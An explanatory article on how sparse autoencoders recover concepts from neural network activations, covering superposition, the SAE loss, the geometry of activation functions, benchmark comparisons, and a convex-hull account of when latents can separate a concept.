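# What sparse autoencoders learn as concepts, and how geometry and optimisation decide it

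## Sparse autoencoders and the question of what they find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers try to interpret each direction as a concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the concepts reported so far, including the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models, barbers and the shadows of dogs in vision models, and binding sites in protein models. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the workings of its parts. Some SAEs are very large; *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports that Gao and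 colleagues trained one with 16 million hidden units on the activations of GPT-4.

Single neurons are poor units for studying a model, even though they are the obvious place to start. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is also the reason researchers build SAEs.

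### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so each token gives a point in a 512-dimensional space. They trained their SAE on a few billion of these points.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign a vector to every word. In early embeddings, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" was close to "king" minus "queen" (*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026). *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines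 the more specific version that matters for SAEs, in which there is a dictionary of more directions than the space has dimensions, and each activation vector can be approximated by a sparse combination of them, with most coefficients equal to zero.

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another. For example, three concepts in a plane could have the unit-length directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only the third concept is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). Measuring the first concept by the dot product with w₁ (multiplying entry by entry, then adding) gives 1.2, although that concept is absent.

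The vector (1.2, 1.6) is also ambiguous, because it equals both 2w₃ and 1.2w₁ + 1.6w₂. Preferring the description with fewer concepts gives 2w₃, which is correct here. Sparsity adds this preference to the method. Compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns, shows that if at most K of N concepts are present at once, the number of dimensions needed for recovery grows only like K log(N/K), under some conditions on the directions. A linear readout needs more dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a requirement that grows like (K²/log K) log(N/K), so concepts can add up linearly inside an activation vector even when a linear readout cannot recover them.

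The interference can be much milder in high dimensions than in the plane. A space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at exact right angles, but O'Neill and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to argue that it has room for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is therefore a feasible way for a network to store sparse concepts, though it remains a hypothesis that networks do store them this way. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of such directions or are just conveniently described by them after the fact.

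### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for the activation vector and z for the code, the list of values of the SAE's hidden units. Each hidden unit is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. The SAE has two halves:

Encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + a)

Decoder: x̂ = Wz + b

The matrix E has one row for each latent, and a holds one bias for each latent. A latent takes the dot product of x with its own row and adds its bias. The result is the latent's pre-activation, and the activation function ReLU turns it into the latent's value. The decoder is purely linear. Each column of W is an atom, the direction that belongs to one latent; the decoder multiplies every atom by its latent's value, adds the results and shifts the sum by a constant vector b. A latent and its atom together make a feature. (Many papers also use "feature" for the thing in the network that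 the SAE is supposed to recover. Here that is a concept.)

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with every entry of z at least 0 and every atom of length 1

The first term is the squared length of the residual, x − x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which for non-negative codes is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. L1 is continuous and convex, and it also favours codes with many exact zeros. The factor 2 follows the preprint *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), whose results use this form; other papers absorb it into λ. The non-negative codes express the idea that a concept only adds to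 a representation, a choice Dorrell calls common but not essential.

ReLU is one of three activation functions in wide use, which Hindupur and colleagues set side by side:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations, provided they are positive, and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and sets it to zero otherwise.

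The training loss depends on the activation function. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, because k sets the number of active latents (L0) in advance. A JumpReLU SAE penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the discontinuities.

### One vector, worked by hand

In this example, the atoms are the three directions from the plane, and each encoder row equals the atom of its latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) ties the encoder and decoder weights in this way. The encoder biases are −1, −1.5 and −1, the decoder bias is zero, λ is 0.1, and the input is x = (2, 1).

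| Latent | Atom | Dot product with x | Bias | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The code is (1, 0, 1), so L0 and L1 are both 2. The reconstruction is w₁ + w₃ = (1.6, 0.8), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.2) and a squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.40, so the loss is 0.60.

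These numbers also show why the atoms need a fixed length. Without that constraint, doubling every atom and halving every latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers L1 to 1 and the loss to 0.40. Making the atoms a hundred times longer, and shrinking the latents to match, lowers the loss to 0.204 and nearly removes the penalty, although the same two latents are active as before. Fixing the atoms at unit length rules out this rescaling, so the penalty can fall only through less activity. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues instead let the atoms take any length and penalised each latent's value multiplied by the length of its atom. Dorrell shows that this version has the same optimal solutions up to rescaling, so any improvement must come from easier training.

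### Choosing the best code and computing one

The loss does not specify how to compute the code. Ideal dictionary learning has no encoder. An optimiser picks the atoms and searches for the best code they allow for each activation vector. An SAE, by contrast, has to produce the code in one pass through one layer, with the same weights for every input.

For x = (2, 1) and the atoms above, the search ends at the code (1.1875, 0, 1.1875). It reconstructs (1.9, 0.95) with a squared error of 0.0125 and a penalty of 0.475, for a loss of 0.4875 compared with the encoder's 0.60. Even the best code falls slightly short of x, because closing the gap would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. The encoder would produce the best code for this input if the biases of latents 1 and 3 were raised from −1 to −0.8125.

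But when the input is (1.2, 1.6), which contains only the third concept, the adjusted encoder returns (0.3875, 0.1, 1.1875), with all three latents active and a loss of 0.6475. The best code is (0, 0, 1.9), with a loss of 0.39. Interference has switched on two latents that should be off. Untying the encoder rows from the atoms would also fix the code for this input, but each latent has only three adjustable numbers, a row of two and a bias, and the same three must work for every input in the dataset. Bricken and colleagues do untie them, and find that latents with similar atoms end up with encoder rows that point further apart than the atoms do, which reduces the crosstalk.

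When the atoms are orthogonal, they don't interfere, and the best value for each latent is ReLU(w·(x − b) − λ), where w is the latent's atom. A one-layer encoder can compute this exactly. In superposition, the atoms can't all be orthogonal, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-layer encoder then cannot recover some sparse codes that a better method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

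The encoder and the objective can each distort a dictionary, so it matters which one a theoretical result is about. Hindupur and colleagues study what different encoders allow an SAE to learn. Dorrell ignores the encoder and studies the properties an optimal solution must have under the loss alone, so his results describe an ideal that trained SAEs approximate to varying degrees.

### From image patches to language models

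The objective comes from the study of vision. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges at a particular orientation and location. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether sparseness could explain this. They modelled 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural scenes as sums of 192 learned patterns, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on activity spread over many coefficients. One penalty they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty. They optimised the coefficients for each patch, then updated the patterns by gradient descent. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns were localised and oriented, much like the response profiles of simple cells. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examines the case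 of more patterns than dimensions.

The 1996 paper notes that the sparseness cost can be read as a prior belief that the coefficients are statistically independent and mostly near zero. Any later method that minimises such a cost makes the same assumption, whether or not it holds for the data.

Work on superposition led researchers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a very simple autoencoder, trained on sparse inputs, represents them in fewer dimensions along directions that are not at right angles. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since put bounds on its loss in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. If real networks do the same, recovering their concepts is a dictionary learning problem. Cunningham and colleagues, one of two groups to take this approach in 2023,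 trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had another language model describe each latent and then predict its activity from the description. By this measure the latents were more interpretable than neurons, random directions or the components that standard matrix methods find, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. They had first tried to build networks without superposition, but still found polysemantic neurons. They had also tried classic dictionary learning algorithms, but deliberately chose the weaker SAE because it scales to large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might recover structure the network itself cannot use. This is an argument for a one-layer encoder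 if the aim is to find what the network can access, because the encoder's limits resemble the network's own. I find no test of that argument in their paper, and it leaves open whether the encoder and the network have the same limits.

### Is the network strange, or the tool?

In many of their runs, Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that were active on only about one token in ten million, almost none of which they could interpret. They judged these latents to be an artefact of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a similar group and saw that its latents had nearly identical encoder rows. The same direction appeared again when he changed the random seed, which he took as a hint that it was a real property of the model, though he could not say what it meant.

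Bricken and colleagues also reported feature splitting, in which a broad feature of a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. They found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) among 512 latents, three among 4,096 and many more among 16,384. Later work found feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off on some of its own instances because a more specific one covers them. For example, a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short". It also found dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs even though SAEs are built on the premise that concepts are rare.

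Each of these results may reflect how dictionary learning works rather than how the network represents concepts. Dorrell thinks dictionary learning would split a hierarchy even if the network contained one. If so, when "base64" disappears from the larger dictionary and only its subtypes remain, we likely can't infer that the network has no general concept of base64 or that it does not organise its concepts in hierarchies.

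## How the activation function fixes the shape of a detectable concept

Every latent of an SAE has an activation region, the set of inputs on which it is active. For a latent to represent only one concept, its region must contain that concept's inputs and exclude all other inputs in the data. Hindupur and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) work out the shapes these regions can take under each common activation function. They conclude that an SAE with the wrong activation function can't give certain concepts their own latent, however well training goes.

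### Activation functions as projections

The orthogonal projection of a vector v onto a set S is the point of S nearest to v, that is, the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖². Hindupur and colleagues show that several activation functions do exactly this to the vector of pre-activations, and differ only in the set:

| Function | Constraint set S | Result for v = (3, −1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Vectors with no negative entry | (3, 0, 2) |
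| TopK, with k = 1 | Vectors with no negative entry and at most k non-zero entries | (3, 0, 0) |
| Step function | Vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1 (after adding ½ to each entry of v) | (1, 0, 1) |

For a vector with entries 3, 2 and −1, ReLU replaces −1 with 0, the nearest non-negative number, whatever the other entries are. Under TopK with k = 1, whether an entry is kept depends on the others. Keeping the 3 leaves a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5 from the original vector, while keeping the 2 leaves 9 + 1 = 10, so TopK keeps the 3.

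JumpReLU is a sum of two pieces, with a threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ · step(v − θ)

If every threshold is 2.5, the ReLU piece for v = (3, −1, 2) is (0.5, 0, 0) and the step piece is (2.5, 0, 0), which add up to (3, 0, 0). The step piece adds back the threshold that the ReLU piece subtracted, so the latent above the threshold keeps its full value.

This projection takes place in the space of codes, and the decoder plays no part in it. Training an SAE is therefore an optimisation problem with two levels:

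Outer problem: choose E, a, W and b to minimise the sum over the data of ‖x − Wz(x) − b‖² + λR(z(x))

Inner problem: z(x) is the point of S nearest to Ex + a

R is the sparsity penalty. (For encoders that aren't a single projection, Hindupur and colleagues allow a more general inner objective than squared distance.) The inner problem, which ideal dictionary learning lacks, shrinks the set of solutions differently for each activation function.

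*AbsTopK* (2025) derives the same three functions differently, as operators that minimise the distance to v plus a sparsity penalty. ReLU then corresponds to an L1 penalty whose weight goes to zero, while JumpReLU and TopK both correspond to an L0 penalty, which the paper gives as the reason they outperform ReLU. This derivation groups JumpReLU with TopK, whereas Hindupur and colleagues group it with ReLU because they focus on where a latent switches on, not the value it then takes.

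### Half-spaces and pyramids

A ReLU latent with encoder row e and bias a is active on an input x when e·x + a > 0. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions). A JumpReLU latent is active when e·x + a > θ, so the threshold θ shifts the boundary but leaves it flat. Either kind of latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else in the data, an assumption called linear separability.

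A TopK latent is active when its pre-activation is positive and among the k largest. Suppose the encoder has N latents and no biases, so each pre-activation is a dot product with the input x. A group of k latents is selected when each of its pre-activations is at least as large as each of the other N − k, which gives k(N − k) inequalities. Each inequality's boundary passes through the origin, so the inputs that select the group form a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base. A single latent is active on the union of the pyramids for all groups that include it, wherever its pre-activation is positive.

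The points (1, 0.2) and (10, 2) lie on one ray from the origin, so every dot product is ten times as large for the second point as for the first. The ranking stays the same, and a TopK encoder without biases activates the same latents for both. A ReLU latent with the row (1, 0) and a bias of −5 has pre-activations of −4 and 5, so it is active only on the second point. Using TopK therefore means assuming that concepts differ in angle. It also means assuming that they all have the same dimension, because a concept whose inputs vary in two directions gets the same number of latents, k, as one whose inputs vary in fifty.

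How strictly the assumption about angles holds depends on the implementation. TopK SAEs typically subtract a learned bias from the input before encoding it, which moves the tip of the pyramids from the origin to that bias. The general SAE formula in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also has a separate encoder bias for each latent, so scaling an input can change the ranking. Take one latent with the row (1, 0) and no bias, and another with the row (0.5, 0) and a bias of 2. Their pre-activations are 1 and 2.5 when the input's first coordinate is 1, but 10 and 7 when it is 10, so with k = 1 TopK selects a different latent for each input. For SAEs of this form, the pyramids are only an approximation, which gets better further from the origin.

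### Two ways for a concept not to fit

The assumption behind ReLU and JumpReLU fails for any concept that no flat boundary isolates. Hindupur and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence that real networks have such concepts. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent networks can store information in a vector's magnitude, in what they call onion features. Park and colleagues described hierarchical categories in language models, and Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles.

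The circles are weaker evidence than they look, because a half-space can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, such as Tuesday from the other six days. It can't isolate something in the middle of the ring. The onion features are a better example, but they come from recurrent networks, and most SAE research is on transformers.

TopK's assumption of equal dimension fails if concepts differ in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a concept's inputs vary. Hindupur and colleagues call this heterogeneity. Here the circles are good evidence, since the days of the week need two dimensions while other work finds a concept like truth along a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that moving an activation vector from the centre of the Wednesday cluster to that of Thursday changes the model's output probabilities smoothly,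 so the arrangement appears to matter to the model's behaviour. (What a decoder can do with curved concepts is a separate matter.)

ReLU and JumpReLU can handle concepts of unequal dimension, because an input can lie in many half-spaces or in few. TopK can handle some concepts that no flat boundary isolates, provided they differ in angle, but none of the three handles both properties.

### SpaDE, an encoder that measures distance

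Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to handle both. Each latent has a prototype p, a point in activation space, and its pre-activation is −s‖x − p‖², where s is a learned scaling factor. Latents with prototypes closer to the input x therefore score higher. The activation function, sparsemax, projects these scores onto the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The projection often lands on a corner or edge of the simplex, where most entries are zero, and the number of active latents can vary from input to input.

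For example, suppose the prototypes are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (10, 2), and s is 0.5. The input (1, 0.2) has squared distances of 0.04, 1.04 and 84.24 from them, which give scores of −0.02, −0.52 and −42.12. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the final values sum to 1. Here that number is −0.77, and the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The input (10, 2) lies on the same ray from the origin, but its code is (0, 0, 1), so no latent is active for both inputs.

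SpaDE's scores are quadratic in the input x, but the ‖x‖² terms cancel when sparsemax compares them. Wherever the same latents are active, SpaDE is therefore exactly a ReLU SAE with encoder rows and biases specific to that region. A latent's activation region is a union of flat-sided pieces around its prototype and can take many more shapes than a half-space.

One drawback is that a SpaDE code always sums to 1, so its values express shares rather than strengths. An L1 penalty would have no effect because the code's L1 norm is constant. SpaDE instead uses a penalty from an earlier method, K-Deep Simplex. This penalty weights each latent's value by the squared distance from x to that latent's prototype, which pulls active prototypes towards the data. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated in Euclidean distance. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it may produce latents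 for special cases if the sparsity setting is too aggressive.

### Clusters, a grammar and photographs

They compared the four SAEs on four datasets and scored latents mainly by F1. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's active inputs that belong to the concept, with recall, the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active. A latent scores 1 when it is active on exactly the concept's inputs.

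The first dataset has six small clusters in the plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distance 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster counts as a concept and has a million points. Each SAE has 128 latents. A line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one of them. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 on both.

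The shape of the region explains only part of this gap. A half-plane can contain an inner cluster and just one outer cluster, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.67. A latent scores 0.5 if it is active on three whole clusters. Hindupur and colleagues plot the five best latents, not just the best one, so the comparison isn't exact, but training seems to have produced worse half-planes than the best the geometry allows.

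TopK's result is harder to reconcile with the theory. All six clusters lie at different angles, which satisfies TopK's assumption, yet it did rather poorly on both the inner and the outer cluster. The smallest k they tried was 4, which is large for two-dimensional data, and they report that TopK learned to represent all of the data with just two latents at right angles. These latents reconstruct the data very well but don't identify the clusters. An SAE can therefore learn a poor dictionary even when the data satisfy its encoder's assumption. The problem wasn't visible in the reconstruction error, which was similar across the SAEs and lowest for TopK.

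The second dataset tests unequal dimension with five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters have about the same total variance, but their intrinsic dimensions are 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting SpaDE matched the number of latents to the dimension almost perfectly. TopK's failure is almost inevitable here, because a few atoms can't capture variance spread evenly over 126 directions. It also depends on using the same k for every input. BatchTopK, a common variant that Hindupur and colleagues did not include, fixes only the average k over a batch.

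For the third dataset, Hindupur and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order, and treated the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. If anything, the comparison favoured the older SAEs, because the researchers reported the best results for those SAEs from a range of settings but kept SpaDE's settings from the toy data.

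The fourth dataset is activations from DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs of ten classes of object. SpaDE had the highest-scoring latents for every class, with perfect scores for the tench (a fish), the English springer (a dog), the French horn and the gas pump. Other SpaDE latents picked out parts of objects, such as the snout and ears of a dog. In all four SAEs, some latents for different classes were active together, although in SpaDE this happened only for certain pairs.

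These SAEs had only 200 latents, while DINOv2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. The experiment shows that SpaDE sorts photographs into classes well, but it doesn't test recovery from superposition, which requires more latents than dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also interpret the variation in ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some classes are more linearly separable than others. A linear classifier trained on the class labels would test this more directly, since a ReLU latent can score badly even on a linearly separable class if the loss doesn't push it towards the right boundary.

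### From clusters to language models

None of the four experiments uses a language model trained on natural text, and in all of them each input belongs to exactly one of the labelled concepts. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this second restriction. It matters because the linear representation hypothesis treats an activation vector as a sum of concepts. Under that hypothesis, a half-space facing along a concept's direction is a sensible shape for the set of inputs in which the concept exceeds a certain strength. Distance from a prototype is a less obviously sensible criterion. If one concept puts an input at (10, 0) and another puts it at (0, 10), an input with both lies at (10, 10), which is as far from either prototype as the origin is.

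*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), co-written by two of SpaDE's designers, tests SpaDE on OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello rather than natural language. It compares how well eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents and between 184 and 260 active at a time, detect illegal moves from how far the model's representation shifts between one move and the next. The measure is the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The raw activations reached 0.68, and the best SAE reached about 0.75.

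A Gated SAE scored best, ahead of SpaDE. A Gated SAE switches each latent on with a linear threshold, so its activation regions are half-spaces, like those of ReLU. This isn't a clean test of concept recovery, because the score depends on distances between whole codes. Cao and colleagues also matched the SAEs only on sparsity; five of the eight came from an earlier project with different input scaling, and accuracy in reconstructing the board varied widely. Still, the result is no evidence that SpaDE's more flexible regions help outside the settings in which its designers first tested it.

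Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger artificial test, with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts are directions that add together, and many are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The test can't show what happens to nonlinear concepts and did not include SpaDE, but it does show how much the activation function matters when concepts are linear. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equivalent. That fits the geometric account, since BatchTopK SAEs usually run with a fixed threshold after training, which makes their regions half-spaces, as JumpReLU's are.

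Matryoshka SAEs found the true concepts best, despite poor reconstruction. They also use BatchTopK, but their loss requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then progressively larger groups. Since the activation function was unchanged, the improvement came from the loss. A more flexible encoder can be worse for interpretation. Matching Pursuit SAEs have a more powerful encoder, which chooses latents one at a time. They reconstructed the data better but didn't learn the true concepts, because they fitted the interference between concepts.

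*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with different training settings and got a very different ranking. With k at 100, plain TopK recovered the concepts best, with an average similarity of 0.825 between each true direction and the closest atom. JumpReLU scored 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. The two studies differ in sparsity and in how they match atoms to concepts, which may account for some of the reversal. But the number of concepts in this benchmark varies between inputs, so if the activation function mattered most, TopK's fixed k should have been a handicap.

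In a real language model, the comparison between architectures also depends on the settings. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on the 12th layer of Gemma-2-2b and found that they behaved alike when few latents were active. When many were active, JumpReLU was much better at predicting labels from a handful of latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in which widths they match, how they measure fidelity and how they treat latents that never activate. There is decent evidence that the choice of SAE changes the dictionary, which supports a weak form of the claim that no SAE is universal. There is much less evidence that the shape of the activation regions predicts which SAE will do better on a language model.

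An SAE may still respond to a concept outside its geometric bounds, even if no latent responds to that concept alone. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their work in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, write of such a concept that "the latent unit will never activate for it". In their toy data, however, ReLU latents are active on the inner clusters as well as on other clusters, and a combination of latents may still identify an inner cluster. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* similarly argues that a mismatch between an SAE's assumptions and the geometry of the activations is no reason by itself to reject the SAE, because a code that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry. Researchers who inspect one latent at a time would still miss a concept that has no latent of its own.

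Activation regions don't capture every assumption in an SAE, either. The encoder processes each image patch separately, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues that this amounts to assuming that the codes of neighbouring patches are independent, which is false for vision models. The paper's alternative encourages neighbouring patches to have similar codes, and it recovered more of the true concepts in synthetic data. On real activations, it improved every indirect measure the paper evaluates, though reconstruction was somewhat worse, but nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the result against. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, propose stating such assumptions explicitly, as a class of probability distributions over concepts and a class of ways in which concepts produce activations. One can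 then ask whether the activations determine the concepts at all, a question that can't be answered from the shape of an activation region.

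## Concepts as sets of inputs

Even if no single latent isolates a concept, several might do so together, if the inputs that activate all of them are exactly the concept's inputs. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when such a combination exists. They define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A latent's activation region is also a set of inputs, so an SAE has learned a concept to the extent that one of its sets matches the concept's. The proofs are short and use standard facts about convex sets. The experimental results are less certain because they come from a single preprint, which Zhang and colleagues have since revised.

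### Which sets count as concepts

Defining a concept as a set of inputs is closer to nominalism, which treats a concept as something people abstract from a collection of examples, than to realism, which treats it as an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances. Zhang and colleagues argue that machine learning is also closer to nominalism, because models learn from examples and researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. The linear representation hypothesis identifies a concept with a direction, but a direction alone doesn't determine which inputs the concept applies to.

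Treating concepts as sets loses some distinctions. In a stock example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are different concepts with the same members. This can also happen by accident in a dataset. If all the Hebrew in the data is scripture and all the scripture is Hebrew, a latent for one is also a latent for the other. Set membership also doesn't record how strongly a latent activates, so an input where its value is 0.1 counts as much as one where it is 10.

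Any collection of inputs is a set, so the definition doesn't determine which sets are worth calling concepts. Zhang and colleagues start from a list of human concepts and compare it with the sets that an SAE picks out. Some of the SAE's sets may match nothing on the list, and researchers disagree about whether to treat these as failures.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines have different concepts, with some overlap. One of their examples is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top Go players and may have come from a general pattern that nobody has yet described. They have firmer evidence from chess, where Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero in 2023 and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

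Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for such concepts. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of labelled sentences. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. They also doubt that a complete map of a network's features would be enough to understand the network, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm.

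One objection is that larger models will converge on human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities will more likely widen the gap, but this prediction leaves open how far any particular network's concepts differ from ours. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more cautious. He questions the common assumption that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks, and concludes only that they may.

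Zhang and colleagues also discuss an essay by Cammarata, *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), about a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Many researchers use it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, but Cammarata interprets it as a detector of one shape that cats and cars share. An online explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, describes a test of a similar idea, that the neuron represents sleekness. If so, images generated to activate it strongly should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Experiments like this produced only cats and cars. The result counts against sleekness, but much less against Cammarata's interpretation, because cats and cars could share a shape that snakes and ferrets lack.

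If a concept is a set of inputs, cats and cars together form one set on either interpretation, so whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether the chosen list of human concepts includes that set.

### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of learning. In each, the SAE may use one latent or a group of latents. A group's joint region is the set of inputs on which all its latents are active.

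- Detection: the joint region contains all of the concept's inputs.
- Separation: it also contains no other inputs in the data.
- Approximation: it matches the concept throughout activation space, including places where there are no data.

For example, suppose each activation vector is a single number x, and the data form three equal clusters, from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5. A latent with the pre-activation x + 1 is active on all three clusters, so it detects them all without separating any from the others. A latent with the pre-activation x − 3.5 separates the right-hand cluster, but it is also active at x = 1,000. Approximating that cluster requires a second latent, such as one with the pre-activation 5.5 − x, which is inactive above 5.5.

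Detection is a very weak condition, because a latent that is always active detects every concept. Most tests of SAEs measure separation, which corresponds to a perfect F1 score. Approximation matters when a network encounters inputs unlike the SAE's training data, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to anomaly detection. They measure its error with a weighting ν, which sets how much each part of activation space counts. The choice of ν can decide the result, because a group of latents that is never active has zero error if ν gives no weight to the region where the concept lies.

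### When latents can separate a concept

The conditions for separation use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them; in the plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. For ReLU latents, Zhang and colleagues prove two criteria:

- One latent can separate a concept if and only if the concept's convex hull does not meet the convex hull of all the other inputs.
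- A group of jointly active latents can separate a concept if and only if the concept's convex hull contains none of the other inputs.

(Strictly, the other inputs must not come arbitrarily close to the concept's hull either.)

Both criteria hold because a pre-activation is a dot product plus a constant. At a weighted average of two inputs, the pre-activation is the same weighted average of its values at those inputs. A latent that is active on all of a concept's inputs is therefore active everywhere in their convex hull, and if the hull contains another input, no choice of latents can exclude it. If the hull contains no other input, each of the other inputs can be separated from it by its own flat boundary, and a finite number of these boundaries will exclude them all. The criterion for a single latent is stricter because the inputs on which it is inactive also form a half-space, which must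 contain the whole hull of the other inputs.

The middle cluster on the line, from 2 to 3, shows the difference. The hull of the other two clusters runs from 0 to 5 and contains the middle one, so one latent can't separate it. Two latents can, with pre-activations A = x − 1.5 and B = 3.5 − x:

| Cluster | Centre | A | B | Both active? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | No |
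| Middle | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Right | 4.5 | 3 | −1 | No |

Each latent is active on two clusters and would look polysemantic on its own, with an F1 score of about 0.67 for the middle cluster, but the pair scores 1. The same reasoning applies to the inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment. The hull of an inner cluster contains no other cluster, so several ReLU latents could isolate it together.

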